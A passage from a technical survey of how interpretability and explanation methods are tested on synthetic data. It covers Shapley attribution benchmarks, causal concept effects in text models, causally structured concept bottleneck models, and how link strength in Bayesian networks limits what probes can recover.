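With D features, there are 2^D sets of known features, and each requires its own conditional expectation. That makes 4 expectations in the example, 2,048 for 11 features and more than a hundred billion for 37. With natural data, a researcher has to estimate each expectation from rows that match the known values. If the features are binary, independent and evenly split, about one row in a thousand matches on ten known features, and one in a million on twenty. With a normal distribution, a formula gives the distribution of the unknown features for any set of known ones, so no combination of values is too rare to handle. There are still 2^D expectations to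 calculate, however, and Liu and colleagues warn that this quickly becomes infeasible as D grows.

Each method's score is the correlation between its attributions and the exact Shapley values. A second score, called faithfulness, is the correlation between the attributions and the change in the expected output when one feature is hidden and all others remain known. The results below are for a small neural network and ρ = 0.5.

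| Method | Correlation with exact Shapley values | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPR | 0.930 | 0.799 |
| SHAP | 0.810 | 0.651 |
| LIME | 0.711 | 0.524 |
| MAPLE | 0.530 | 0.478 |
| Random weights | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| L2X | −0.014 | 0.000 |
| breakDown | −0.127 | 0.110 |

SHAPR is a version of SHAP that estimates how the features depend on each other, whereas SHAP treats them as independent. The exact values in this test take the dependence into account, so SHAPR's lead comes partly from how the test defines those values. XAI-Bench can also compute the values with unknown features drawn independently, and SHAP might well do better than SHAPR under that definition.

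L2X did no better than random weights, but this is weak evidence against it. The original version used a million training samples to perform well, and Liu and colleagues limited it to 1,000 to save computation. The last-place ranking of breakDown also depends on the score. It came first, with 0.562, on a third score, monotonicity, which concerns the order of the features' effects as the features are revealed one by one. But random weights reached 0.525 on that score and LIME only 0.517, so monotonicity hardly distinguishes good attributions from bad ones.

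The disagreement can be even larger. In a simulation of a wine-quality dataset, SHAPR had a correlation of 0.945 with the exact Shapley values, the highest of all methods. On ROAR, which scores a method after retraining the model without the features that method ranks highest, SHAPR got 0.549 and random weights got 0.698.

### The correlation sweep

Liu and colleagues also varied ρ from 0 to nearly 1 and found that attributions generally became less faithful as the correlation increased. On data with a linear label, most methods scored above 0.9 when the features were independent. LIME's score fell by as much as 90% at ρ = 0.99. MAPLE, which combines a local linear model with a search for similar training examples, stayed fairly stable on two of the datasets but did much worse when explaining a decision tree.

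The apparent failure of attribution methods on correlated features may partly reflect the score used in the sweep. The sweep measured faithfulness, and which attributions score well on faithfulness also changes with ρ, as the example with output 2x1 + x2 shows.

| ρ | Shapley value of x1 | Shapley value of x2 | Change if x1 is hidden | Change if x2 is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
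| 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.35 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 1.63 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

When the features are independent, the two standards agree exactly. At ρ = 0.9 they rank the features in opposite orders, so the exact Shapley values would get the worst possible faithfulness score for this input. The effect of hiding one feature is a poor measure of its overall contribution if the other feature already reveals most of the hidden feature's value. Some of the decline could therefore occur even for a method that made no errors. Scoring a sweep against the exact Shapley values would show how much of the decline is due to the methods.

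More recent results still depend on the standard, as the 2026 tests by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues showed when the plain gradient came out ahead.

### The effect of a concept on a text model

Users of a language model may want to know the effect of a concept, such as a job applicant's education, rather than of single words. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of this kind. It uses a known causal model to create the inputs but takes the right answer from the language model under study. This avoids the blame problem, in which a wrong explanation could be the fault of either the explanation method or the language model.

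A structural causal model, with random noise as its external variables, first generates values for the concepts. GPT-4o then writes a text that expresses these values, using a randomly chosen persona (for example, a few facts about a nurse's life) and a randomly chosen template for the text's structure. Without the persona and template, the texts would be repetitive, because GPT-4o always picks the most probable next word.

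A counterfactual is made by setting one concept to a new value, keeping the noise the same, and updating all concepts that depend on the changed one. GPT-4o then writes a new text with the same persona and template. The difference between the studied model's predictions for the original and new texts is the true effect of the change for this example. GPT-4o chooses the most probable word each time because random word choices would add differences unrelated to the concept.

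There are three datasets, each with at least eight concepts and texts of more than 300 words on average.

- **Workplace violence.** The texts are interviews with nurses, and the model predicts the likelihood of experiencing violence at work. The graph is adapted from a study of nurses in Minnesota.
- **Disease detection.** The texts are posts in a medical forum. The disease is the cause of the symptoms, so the model has to reason from effects to their cause.
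- **CV screening.** The texts are personal statements, and the model rates the applicant. Gender affects the rating only through other concepts, such as education and work experience.

Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on the generated texts, and used Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without training on the task. They used four families of explanation methods. Matching methods look for a similar text in which the concept has the new value, and take the difference between the model's predictions for the two texts. Counterfactual generation uses a language model to edit the original text. Concept erasure removes the linearly encoded information about a concept from the model's activations. Concept attribution divides credit among concepts by a version of Shapley values, and the researchers used it only for rankings over the whole dataset.

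The error distance in the following table is the average of three measures of how far the explanation is from the true effect. Order-faithfulness is the proportion of comparisons in which the explanation puts two concept changes in the right order, so guessing would give about 0.5.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
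| Matching, predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching, predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence embeddings | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, pretrained encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactual generation | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Concept erasure (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method finds similar texts with an encoder trained on the prediction task. Its error distance was much lower for DeBERTa (0.16) than for GPT-4o (0.48). This is probably because the encoder was trained on the same kind of data as DeBERTa and represents the texts in a similar way, whereas there is no reason to expect GPT-4o to do so.

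The poor result for counterfactual generation is more surprising, because this approach had beaten matching on CEBaB, an earlier benchmark of restaurant reviews. People wrote the counterfactuals in CEBaB by editing reviews. Toker and colleagues argue that language models did well there because they edit texts much as people do, and that this is weak evidence that they estimate causal effects well.

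In the running example, a text mentions X and Y1, and a model predicts 1 if Y1 is + and 0 otherwise. Changing X from − to + in the causal model raises the probability that Y1 is + from 0.2 to 0.8, so the average effect on the prediction is 0.6. But someone who edits only the mention of X in the text will find no effect. The prompts in the main comparison allowed downstream concepts to change, but the language model had to guess how they would change without access to the equations.

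Rankings of concepts over a whole dataset were also unreliable. For three selected combinations of dataset and model, the researchers list the three concepts that each of up to four methods ranked highest. Only one of the nine lists contains the three concepts with the largest true effects.

Because the causal model is known, the same data can also show whether the models have learned the effects built into it. To measure this, Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the predicted probabilities when a concept changes. These are the averages for workplace violence.

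| | Race | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.484 | 1.271 | 1.154 |
| Qwen-2.5 (fine-tuned) | 0.691 | 1.314 | 1.045 |
| DeBERTa (fine-tuned) | 0.350 | 1.192 | 0.758 |
| GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.594 | 0.300 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.224 | 0.227 | 0.226 |

They conclude that some language models, such as GPT-4o, respond very little to demographic concepts, possibly because developers trained them not to. The results support this only in part. GPT-4o was more sensitive to race here than any other model in the study, and its sensitivity exceeded the true effect. A simpler explanation for the low values is that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 never saw the training data, so they could not have learned the associations the researchers built into it. Both were also less sensitive than the fine-tuned models to headache and general weakness, which are not demographic concepts.

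### Concept bottlenecks arranged as a graph

The methods so far explain a finished model, whereas a concept-based model is supposed to need no separate explanation. In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, an encoder predicts all concepts from the input, and a simple function predicts the answer from the concepts. This amounts to a flat graph in which every concept is a direct cause of the answer and no concept affects another. For example, if cough is a concept and lung cancer is the answer, cough is a cause of lung cancer in this graph.

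The causally reliable concept bottleneck model, or C²BM, of De Felice and colleagues uses a directed graph instead. It predicts each variable that has parents from a weighted sum of their values:

V_i = Σ θ_ij V_j (over the parents j of i)

A separate small network computes the weights θ for each input, so the same arrow can have a positive weight for one patient and a negative weight for another.

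De Felice and colleagues build the graph in two steps. They first run Greedy Equivalence Search, an algorithm that adds arrows while this improves the fit to the data and then removes unhelpful ones. It leaves a link undirected if the data do not determine its direction. They then use a language model to choose whether each undirected link should point one way, point the other way or be deleted. They give the model relevant passages from retrieved documents, collect ten answers and use the most frequent one.

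On samples from the five bnlearn networks, the known graphs make it possible to count the errors.

| Network | True arrows | Errors, flat graph | Errors, search alone | Errors, search and language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| ALARM | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

The flat graph is a weak baseline because it has more errors on every network than an empty graph, which would have one error for each true arrow. The combined method still makes far fewer errors than the empty graph. It made ten errors on ALARM, while K2 made two in the 1990s, but K2 was given the correct order of the variables in advance.

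Most of the language model's improvement came on the Sachs network, where it removed ten errors. De Felice and colleagues supplied the documents for this network themselves because suitable ones were hard to find online, and they mention the Sachs paper as an example. In a separate comparison, the language model made 12 errors without the documents and 7 with them. So at least some of the improvement may come from reading about the published network, which would not be possible for a system nobody has described yet.

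More data also reduced the procedure's errors, from 31 with 100 samples from ALARM to 9 with 1,000. Another 9,000 samples brought no improvement.

### Accuracy with wrong graphs and missing concepts

C²BM predicted the chosen target variable about as accurately as an ordinary neural network on all five Bayesian networks. This also held when De Felice and colleagues damaged the graph by reversing, removing and adding arrows. Accuracy fell by at most 1.6 percentage points on any Bayesian network as the share of damaged arrows rose from 5% to 100%.

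They present this as evidence of robustness, which it is for someone who only needs predictions. But if a model predicts equally well with a false graph, good predictions are no evidence that its graph is true, and that is a problem for interpretability. They also prove that C²BM can approximate any function of the input whatever the graph. The proof uses the weights θ, which depend on the input and can therefore carry information that the parents do not. Suppose the graph wrongly makes Y1 the parent of Y2. If the input reveals Y2, the model can still predict it correctly by choosing a suitable weight for Y1 for each input. The explanation would then attribute the prediction to Y1, although the information came from the weight.

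An experiment with missing concepts shows how large this effect can be. The researchers kept only smoking and the target, dyspnea (shortness of breath), in one version of Asia, and only seven of the 37 variables in one version of ALARM. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Asia | Asia, reduced | ALARM | ALARM, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 71.0 | 71.0 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
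| Concept bottleneck, linear | 71.2 | 56.0 | 62.7 | 52.7 |
| Stochastic concept bottleneck | 70.7 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 53.5 |
| Concept embedding model | 71.1 | 69.7 | 60.8 | 61.8 |
| C²BM | 71.4 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 60.5 |

In the standard Asia network, the probability of dyspnea is 0.55 for smokers and 0.32 for non-smokers, and half of all patients smoke. Predictions of dyspnea based only on smoking status can therefore be correct at most 62% of the time. The stochastic concept bottleneck, which models the correlations between concepts, has an accuracy at this limit. C²BM's accuracy is nine percentage points higher, so it must be using information other than smoking status.

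De Felice and colleagues explain that C²BM passes on the remaining information from the input through its embeddings, internal vectors without a human-readable meaning. Concept embedding models have a similar side channel, and they kept their accuracy too. Such a channel helps when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is in practice. But a doctor who saw smoking as the only listed reason for a prediction would be misled about what the prediction was based on.

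### Correcting a concept

The graph makes a clearer difference when someone corrects a concept. De Felice and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their true values, working from the top of the graph down, and measured the accuracy of the variables further down. C²BM improved more than the other models after fewer corrections. In the running example, if a user corrects X, C²BM also updates Y1 and Y2, whereas a flat model leaves the other concepts unchanged. The advantage comes mainly from the intermediate concepts. When the researchers corrected one concept at a time and looked only at the final answer, C²BM and the other models improved by similar amounts.

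This test suits a model in which information flows only along the arrows. Suppose the user corrects Y1 instead. Learning that Y1 is + should make X = + more likely, which should change the prediction for Y2. C²BM can't make this update, because X comes before Y1 in the graph. Changing Y1 in the world would leave X unchanged, but a correction only reveals the value Y1 already had. The stochastic concept bottleneck can update in both directions, but the score did not reflect this ability because the corrections started with the causes and only variables further down were scored.

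The graph does guarantee that an intervention blocks a path. An experiment with photographs of faces used a deliberately biased hiring rule, in which attractiveness affected the decision only through a variable called "qualified". After this variable was fixed, attractiveness had no effect on C²BM's decision. In a linear concept bottleneck its effect was still 21.9%, because every concept in that model connects directly to the answer.

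### The same networks divided among institutions

Fenoglio, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Concept-Based Models*, reuse the five bnlearn networks to study federated learning, in which several institutions (such as hospitals) train a shared model without exchanging their data. Each institution in this study has labels for only some of the concepts and knows only part of the graph. The researchers also add, remove and reverse arrows in these partial graphs to imitate errors or sabotage.

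A server combines the partial graphs by a weighted vote. For every pair of variables, each institution that knows both reports its confidence in three options: an arrow one way, an arrow the other way, and no arrow. The server chooses the option with the largest total, then removes any cycles. When a new institution adds a concept, the shared model gains a component for that concept, and the components whose inputs have not changed keep their parameters.

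With C²BM as the shared model, the federated version predicted the target nearly as well as a version trained on all the data in one place.

| Network | Accuracy, all data in one place (%) | Accuracy, federated (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 80.3 | 80.4 |
| Sachs | 77.9 | 76.2 |
| Insurance | 74.8 | 74.2 |
| ALARM | 72.8 | 73.3 |
| Hailfinder | 73.5 | 72.0 |

It also covered all the concepts that influence the target, while models that each institution trained alone covered only 47% of them on Asia. The paper reports very low accuracy for these separate models, partly because Fenoglio and colleagues assign chance-level accuracy to any variable that a model cannot predict.

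Like the accuracies of the original C²BM, these are weak evidence about interpretability, because high accuracy does not require a correct graph or even any concepts. An ordinary neural network trained in the federated setting reached 80.5% on Asia. The stronger evidence is that an institution can inspect and correct concepts for which it has no labels, and that these corrections improve the other predictions about as much as in the centrally trained model.

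### Finding variables without labels

A sparse autoencoder has to find variables from a model's activations alone, whereas a concept-based model learns from labels for its concepts. In *Can Sparse Autoencoders Make Sense of Latent Representations?*, Viktoria Schuster (2024) tested sparse autoencoders on simulated data with known hidden variables and found that they recovered the variables only to some extent.

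Results of this kind are hard to transfer to language models because samples from a typical Bayesian network are not sparse. Sparse autoencoders assume that only a few of many features are active at a time. In the running example, each variable is + half the time. If a network had 37 such binary variables and a model used one direction for each, about 18 directions would be active in an average sample. Drawing the probability tables at random does not fix this, since random tables tend to bring variables closer to even odds.

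Nor is it enough to make the cause rare. Suppose X is + with probability 0.02 and each child still copies it with probability 0.8. A child is then + with probability

0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.2 = 0.212

which is about ten times as often as X. Nearly all + children are copying errors, and observing one raises the probability that X is + only to 0.075. To keep the children rare, the researcher needs an asymmetric table. If a child is + with probability 0.8 when X is + and 0.005 when X is −, it is + in only about 2% of samples, and observing one raises the probability of X = + to 0.77.

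## What coupling strength allows a method to recover

The probability tables determine how strongly each child depends on X and how often the children are +. In the running example, where X is + half the time, the strength is a single number, p. If p is too low, there is almost nothing for a method to find. If it is too high, the three variables become so similar that a method can hardly distinguish them.

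### From no link to near-copies

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence per child, log(p/(1 − p)) | 0 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 4.60 |
| Mutual information of X and a child, 1 − H(p), in bits | 0 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Correlation between the children, (2p − 1)² | 0 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| Samples needed to detect that correlation | no number is enough | 310 | 60 | 20 | 9 |
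| Share of samples in which the children differ, 2p(1 − p) | 50% | 42% | 32% | 18% | 2% |

Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a variable with probabilities p and 1 − p. X has a correlation of 2p − 1 with each child. The correlation between the children is (2p − 1)², because the dependence passes through two links.

The fourth row assumes a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation. If the children were independent, their measured correlation in N samples would typically be about 1/√N away from zero, so the test needs roughly 8/ρ² samples to detect a correlation of ρ. (This is somewhat too many for strong links. At p = 0.99, six samples are enough.)

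At p = 0.55, the children have a correlation of only 0.01, and detecting it takes about 80,000 samples. A model trained to predict the next token also gains little from learning such a weak link. Using Y1 to predict Y2 reduces its average loss by at most their mutual information, which is 0.10 bits at p = 0.8, about 0.001 at p = 0.6 and 0.00007 at p = 0.55, compared with a total uncertainty about Y2 of one bit. For weak links this gain is approximately (2p − 1)⁴/(2 ln 2), so halving 2p − 1 divides it by 16. When the link is this weak, a model can predict almost as well as possible without representing X, and a method that finds no representation of X in such a model is probably right.

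Strong links cause the opposite problem. At p = 0.99, all three variables have the same value in 98% of samples. An internal direction that tracks only Y1 matches X 99% of the time, so a researcher could easily mistake it for one that tracks X. In a test set of 100 samples, there is a 14% chance that the children never differ. The researcher can add more samples in which the children differ to the test set, but adding them to the training set would change the distribution the model is supposed to learn.

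One quantity captures both problems: the information that the second child adds about X once the first is known.

H(p² + (1 − p)²) − H(p)

The information that the second child adds about X once the first is known is zero at p = 0.5, where the second child carries no information, and at p = 1, where the first child already determines X. It is 0.10 bits at p = 0.7, 0.18 at 0.8, 0.21 at 0.9 and 0.06 at 0.99, with a maximum near p = 0.88. At that maximum, a model that combines both children has the greatest advantage over one that treats the first child as a copy of X. The three networks of Mohammadpour and Franke, with p between 0.7 and 0.9, are all in the favourable range.

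### How the probe ceiling moves

The highest accuracy a probe for X can reach also depends on the number of children the model has seen. The best guess for X is the value that most of those children have.

| p | 1 or 2 children | 3 or 4 | 5 or 6 | 11 or 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |
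| 0.99 | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Adding a second, fourth or sixth child doesn't raise the ceiling, because the extra child can at most turn a majority of one into a tie.

In a network with links of different strengths, each latent variable has its own limit on how well it can be recovered, so a researcher should compare each probe with the limit for its variable before averaging.

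When links are very weak, the ceiling rises slowly as children are added, and at p = 0.55 it takes about 270 children to reach 95%. The ceiling is already near 100% with one child when links are very strong, so more children can barely raise it. Going from one child to three adds about ten percentage points at p = 0.8 but only one at p = 0.99, where a model that combines its evidence is therefore barely more accurate than one that doesn't.

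### A hidden cause needs three children

Mohammadpour and Franke train their models on triplets that nearly all include X. If X never appears in the training data, its children may not determine its value.

Suppose Y1 copies X with probability p1 and Y2 copies X with probability p2, and let a1 = 2p1 − 1 and a2 = 2p2 − 1. The correlation between the children is a1·a2. Since each child is + half the time, this correlation is all we can learn from the data, and many pairs of p1 and p2 give the same value.

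| p1 | p2 | Correlation between Y1 and Y2 | Probability of X = + after two + children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 1 |

In the last row, X always equals Y1, so no hidden variable is needed. A researcher who built the network with p = 0.8 and scored a probe against 0.94 would be using a target that the model could not have learned from its data. Someone who knew that the two links were equally strong could take the square root of 0.36 and recover p, but no one could infer from the data that the links are equally strong.

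A third child solves the problem. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, needed a solution for weak supervision, in which several unreliable sources label data that nobody has labelled by hand. To find interviews with Bernie Sanders in television news, for example, an analyst might combine face detection with a search for his name in the captions. Each source is a child of the unknown true label, and the task is to estimate how accurate each one is. If the sources are independent given the label, there are three correlations for three unknowns:

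ρ12 = a1·a2, ρ13 = a1·a3, ρ23 = a2·a3

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves a1², so

|a1| = √(ρ12·ρ13 / ρ23)

Suppose the correlations are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then a1 = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8, and the same calculation gives a2 = 0.6 and a3 = 0.4. The three children copy X with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

The correlations don't determine the signs, since the names of X's values are arbitrary. Fu and colleagues choose the signs by assuming the sources are better than random on average.

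The formula fails as the links approach p = 0.5, because it divides by a correlation that is close to zero. With 10,000 samples, each measured correlation is off by about 0.01. At p = 0.8, the resulting estimate of a1 is still accurate to about 0.01. At p = 0.55, the true correlations are only 0.01, so the measured ones may well be zero or have the wrong sign. The formula also fails if just one child, say Y3, does not depend on X. Both ρ13 and ρ23 are then zero, the formula gives 0/0, and the researcher has only two informative children. With more than three children, she can apply the formula to all triplets and take the mean or median, as Fu and colleagues do.

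The running example is symmetric, since a child is equally likely to copy a + and a −. For asymmetric tables, *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) proves that three conditionally independent children are still enough if the probabilities of the hidden variable's values are known. The upper bound on the error shrinks only as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of samples, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data.

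### Chains and trees

In a chain where each variable copies the previous one with probability p, the correlation between two variables k steps apart is (2p − 1)^k. At p = 0.8, the correlation is 0.6 for neighbours, 0.08 after five steps and 0.006 after ten, which would take about 220,000 samples to detect. At p = 0.9, it is still 0.11 after ten steps, and about 700 samples are enough to detect it. Testing whether a method finds long-range dependence therefore requires strong links, but these also make neighbouring variables nearly identical.

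A tree can compensate for this decay, because the number of distant variables grows. Suppose each variable has d children, and only the leaves at depth n are observed. Mossel, in *Survey*, a review of how information spreads through trees, gives the exact condition for the leaves to remain informative about the root however deep the tree is:

d(2p − 1)² > 1

For two children per variable (d = 2), this means p must be above about 0.854. The threshold is 0.789 for three children and 0.75 for four. For a chain, where d = 1, no p below 1 is high enough.

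The condition comes from a limit on how much information the leaves carry about the root. A single leaf has a correlation of (2p − 1)^n with the root, so it carries at most (2p − 1)^(2n) bits about it. The d^n leaves together carry no more than the sum of what each carries alone, which is at most [d(2p − 1)²]^n bits. If d(2p − 1)² is below 1, this bound goes to zero as n grows. At p = 0.8 and d = 2 it is 0.72, so the 1,024 leaves of a ten-level tree contain less than 0.04 bits about the root. If a probe fails to find the root in a model trained on those leaves, the failure is not evidence about the probe's quality.

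Above the threshold, a simple majority vote of the leaves guesses the root better than chance at any depth. Some more elaborate procedures need stronger coupling. The parsimony method from biology works up from the leaves and gives each variable the value that most of its children have, leaving ties open until the end. On a binary tree, it needs p above 0.875. With three children per variable, taking the majority at every level requires p above 0.833, although the leaves are informative above 0.789.

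The loss comes from storing only one value per variable and discarding how certain it is. A neural network that works through the tree level by level could have the same problem if it passed on each variable's most probable value instead of a probability. It could then fail to recover the root at coupling strengths where the data still partly determine it.

Another option is to avoid the threshold. *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) uses tables in which any pair of children has only one possible parent, so the leaves determine the whole tree. The researchers can then weaken the dependence in a controlled way.

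### Several parents

So far, a single number has described each link. One number is not enough when a variable has more than one parent, because the effect of one parent can depend on the value of another.

The clearest case is exclusive-or. Let A and B be independent fair coins, and let C be + with probability 0.99 if they differ and 0.01 if they are the same. If we know only A, C is still + half the time, because B is equally likely to match A or not. The same is true if we know only B. Each parent alone has zero correlation and zero mutual information with C, so a method that examines variables only in pairs will find all three unrelated. Together, the parents provide 0.92 bits about C, as much as X provides about a child at p = 0.99.

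Two strong effects can also cancel, as the direct and indirect effects did in the example from Averin and colleagues. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, give a less obvious case in the same three-variable network:

X1 = noise
X2 = a12·X1 + noise
X3 = a13·X1 + a23·X2 + noise

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. If the weights are positive, knowing the common effect X3 creates a negative dependence between X1 and X2, while the arrow from X1 to X2 creates a positive one. The two cancel if a12 = a13·a23, for example when a12 is 0.81 and a13 and a23 are both 0.9. All three links are then strong, but X1 and X2 are independent once X3 is known. The PC algorithm, a standard method for reconstructing graphs by testing for independence, would therefore delete the arrow between them.

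A model can therefore make the best prediction without using a strong arrow. With these weights, the best prediction of X2 from X1 and X3 does not depend on X1, even though X1 is the only parent of X2.

### Faithfulness and strong faithfulness

A distribution is faithful to a graph if it has no conditional independences beyond those the graph implies. The exclusive-or example and the cancelling weights both violate this condition. The usual defence of assuming faithfulness is that violations require an exact coincidence. Drawing the parameters of a normal or discrete network at random from a continuous distribution produces an exact violation with probability zero.

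With a finite number of samples, however, a near violation of faithfulness is about as bad as an exact one. If B in the exclusive-or example is + with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, A and C have a correlation of about 0.02 in absolute value, which takes about 21,000 samples to detect. For any number of samples, some faithful networks are too close to a violation for a researcher to recognize them as faithful.

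*Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2012; first published in 2003) therefore proposes a stricter condition for normally distributed variables: every correlation or conditional correlation that the graph does not force to be zero must exceed some margin τ in absolute value. For a fixed number of variables, the PC algorithm works reliably with n samples if τ is of the order of 1/√n. Roughly, τ = 0.1 corresponds to 100 samples, 0.01 to 10,000 and 0.001 to a million.

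Uhler and colleagues asked how many networks meet this condition. They generated random graphs with ten variables, each linked to two others on average, and drew the weights uniformly from −1 to 1. Nearly all of these networks violated the condition at τ = 0.1, about 90% at 0.01 and about 70% at 0.001. So even with roughly a million samples, most of these small, sparse networks contained at least one dependence too weak to detect reliably.

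They also proved lower bounds on the share of violations for particular graph shapes. For ten variables and τ = 0.01, their formulas give the following bounds.

| Graph, ignoring the directions of arrows | Share of violations is at least |
|---|---|
| Tree | 9% |
| Single loop | 37% |
| One source and one final variable, joined through eight others | over 99.9% |

Loops matter because they provide more than one path between two variables, and effects along different paths can cancel. A tree has only one path between any two variables. When Uhler and colleagues repeated the simulations without weights close to zero, violations became much less common in trees but hardly less common in the graphs with many paths, even when every weight was at least 0.75 in absolute value.

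A test that raises the coupling strength and expects recovery to improve is therefore sensible for the running example, which is a tree, but it may fail in a dense graph for reasons unrelated to the method. (The exact shares apply to linear networks with normal noise and would be different for binary tables.)

A single undetected dependence can also cause more than one error. Averin and colleagues explain that when a test misses a dependence, the algorithm deletes a true arrow and may then lack the information to direct other arrows. They consider the accuracy of independence tests the most fragile assumption in practice.

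Strong faithfulness is demanding because it covers every pair of variables given every possible set of known variables, and most methods use only some of these dependences. But Uhler and colleagues found only slightly fewer violations when they checked just the linked pairs and smaller sets of known variables. For small known networks, a researcher can calculate all the relevant dependences before training anything, then discard networks in which an arrow is almost undetectable, or at least report them separately.

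### Random tables are mostly weak

Researchers who draw probability tables at random rarely report how strong the resulting links are. For a binary variable with one binary parent, the natural measure is the difference between the table's two entries, which is 2p − 1 in the running example. If both entries are drawn independently from the same uniform distribution, the average absolute difference is a third of the distribution's range.

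| Entries drawn from | Average difference | Equivalent p | Largest possible difference | Share of links with a difference below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.13 | 0.57 | 0.4 | 44% |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 31% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 | 19% |

The first range comes from Jiang and colleagues' simulations of linear representations, and the second comes from Liu and colleagues' work on log posteriors. In the second range, the strongest possible link is as strong as the links in the running example at p = 0.8. An average link corresponds to p = 0.6, where a parent provides 0.03 bits about its child. Two children with such links to the same parent have a correlation of 0.04, which takes about 5,000 samples to detect.

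Additional parents weaken the individual links further. With three binary parents, the table has eight entries, and the average effect of one parent is the difference between two averages of four entries each. For entries between 0.2 and 0.8, and with the other two parents independent and evenly split, this difference is typically about 0.1, equivalent to p = 0.55. The parents together can still affect the child considerably, but much of that effect is like exclusive-or, where the effect of one parent depends on the others.

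The same averaging can reveal part of the graph, because it pulls variables far from the roots toward even odds. Gogoshin and colleagues point out that a variable with a lopsided distribution is therefore unlikely to be at the end of the graph, which can help to reconstruct the order of the variables. A method could get some arrows right by exploiting how the tables were drawn, and it would lose this advantage on natural data.

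Varying the Dirichlet parameters, the remedy mentioned earlier, also changes the strength of the links. Values below 1 push the entries toward 0 and 1, which makes the links stronger on average. With both parameters at 0.5, the average difference between the entries in a table with one binary parent rises to 0.41. As the parameters approach zero, this average approaches only 0.5, because both entries end up at the same extreme half the time. Each link then either makes the child a near-copy or near-opposite of its parent or has almost no effect, and recovery is hardest in these two cases. To get links of moderate strength, a researcher can choose the difference between the entries first and then draw their average at random.

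## Experiments that vary the dependence between variables

A researcher could measure the effect of coupling strength directly by training models on the same network with different probability tables and keeping everything else fixed. Few experiments do this, and most vary something related, such as how far dependence reaches along a sequence, which variables the model sees, or whether the exact posterior splits into independent parts. Each of these can change while the individual links keep their strength, so a result about one need not hold for the others.

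### Hidden Markov processes as repeated networks

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on several hidden Markov processes running side by side. A hidden Markov process is a Bayesian network repeated over time. The hidden states form a chain, S1 → S2 → S3 → ..., and each state has an arrow to its own output. Every step uses the same two probability tables, one for the next state and one for the output.

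Three of the five processes are of a type called Mess3, which has three states and three outputs. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.7 and changes to each of the other two with probability 0.15. The output then indicates the new state with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2. Before any output, each state has a probability of 1/3. One output raises the probability of the state it indicates to 0.6, and a second identical output raises it to 0.73. The three probabilities add up to 1, so a model can store them in two dimensions.

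The other two processes, called Bloch Walks, simulate measurements on a quantum bit. They are not ordinary Bayesian networks, because no finite number of hidden states can reproduce them. Two dimensions are still enough, as before, to represent everything a model needs for prediction.

At each step, one of 432 tokens encodes the five outputs. The token itself doesn't show which outputs it encodes, so the model has to learn from the sequences that there are five processes.

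A model could represent the posterior over the five hidden states in two ways. A joint representation has an entry for every combination of their values, which takes 3^5 − 1 = 242 dimensions. A factored representation stores a separate posterior for each hidden state, which takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. The factored representation loses no information if the hidden states are independent under the posterior, but otherwise it omits the dependence between them.

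### Independent processes and chains

In the simplest experiment, the five processes do not influence each other. Shai and colleagues counted how many directions account for 95% of the variance in the final layer's activations. For the transformer, this count was about 100 before training and 11 after it. By the same measure, the exact joint posteriors need 135 directions and the factored ones need 10. The main model, with 120 dimensions, was too narrow to hold the full joint representation, but a model with 480 dimensions gave a similar result.

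A linear probe could not distinguish a representation of the joint posterior from one that keeps a separate posterior for each process. Each process's posterior is a sum of entries in the joint posterior, so a probe can read it from either. The researchers therefore looked for a separate subspace for each process by varying its outputs while holding those of the other four fixed. The dimensions of the five subspaces summed to 14, and together the subspaces spanned 12 dimensions. These two numbers would be equal if the subspaces shared no directions, so the small difference means they were almost separate.

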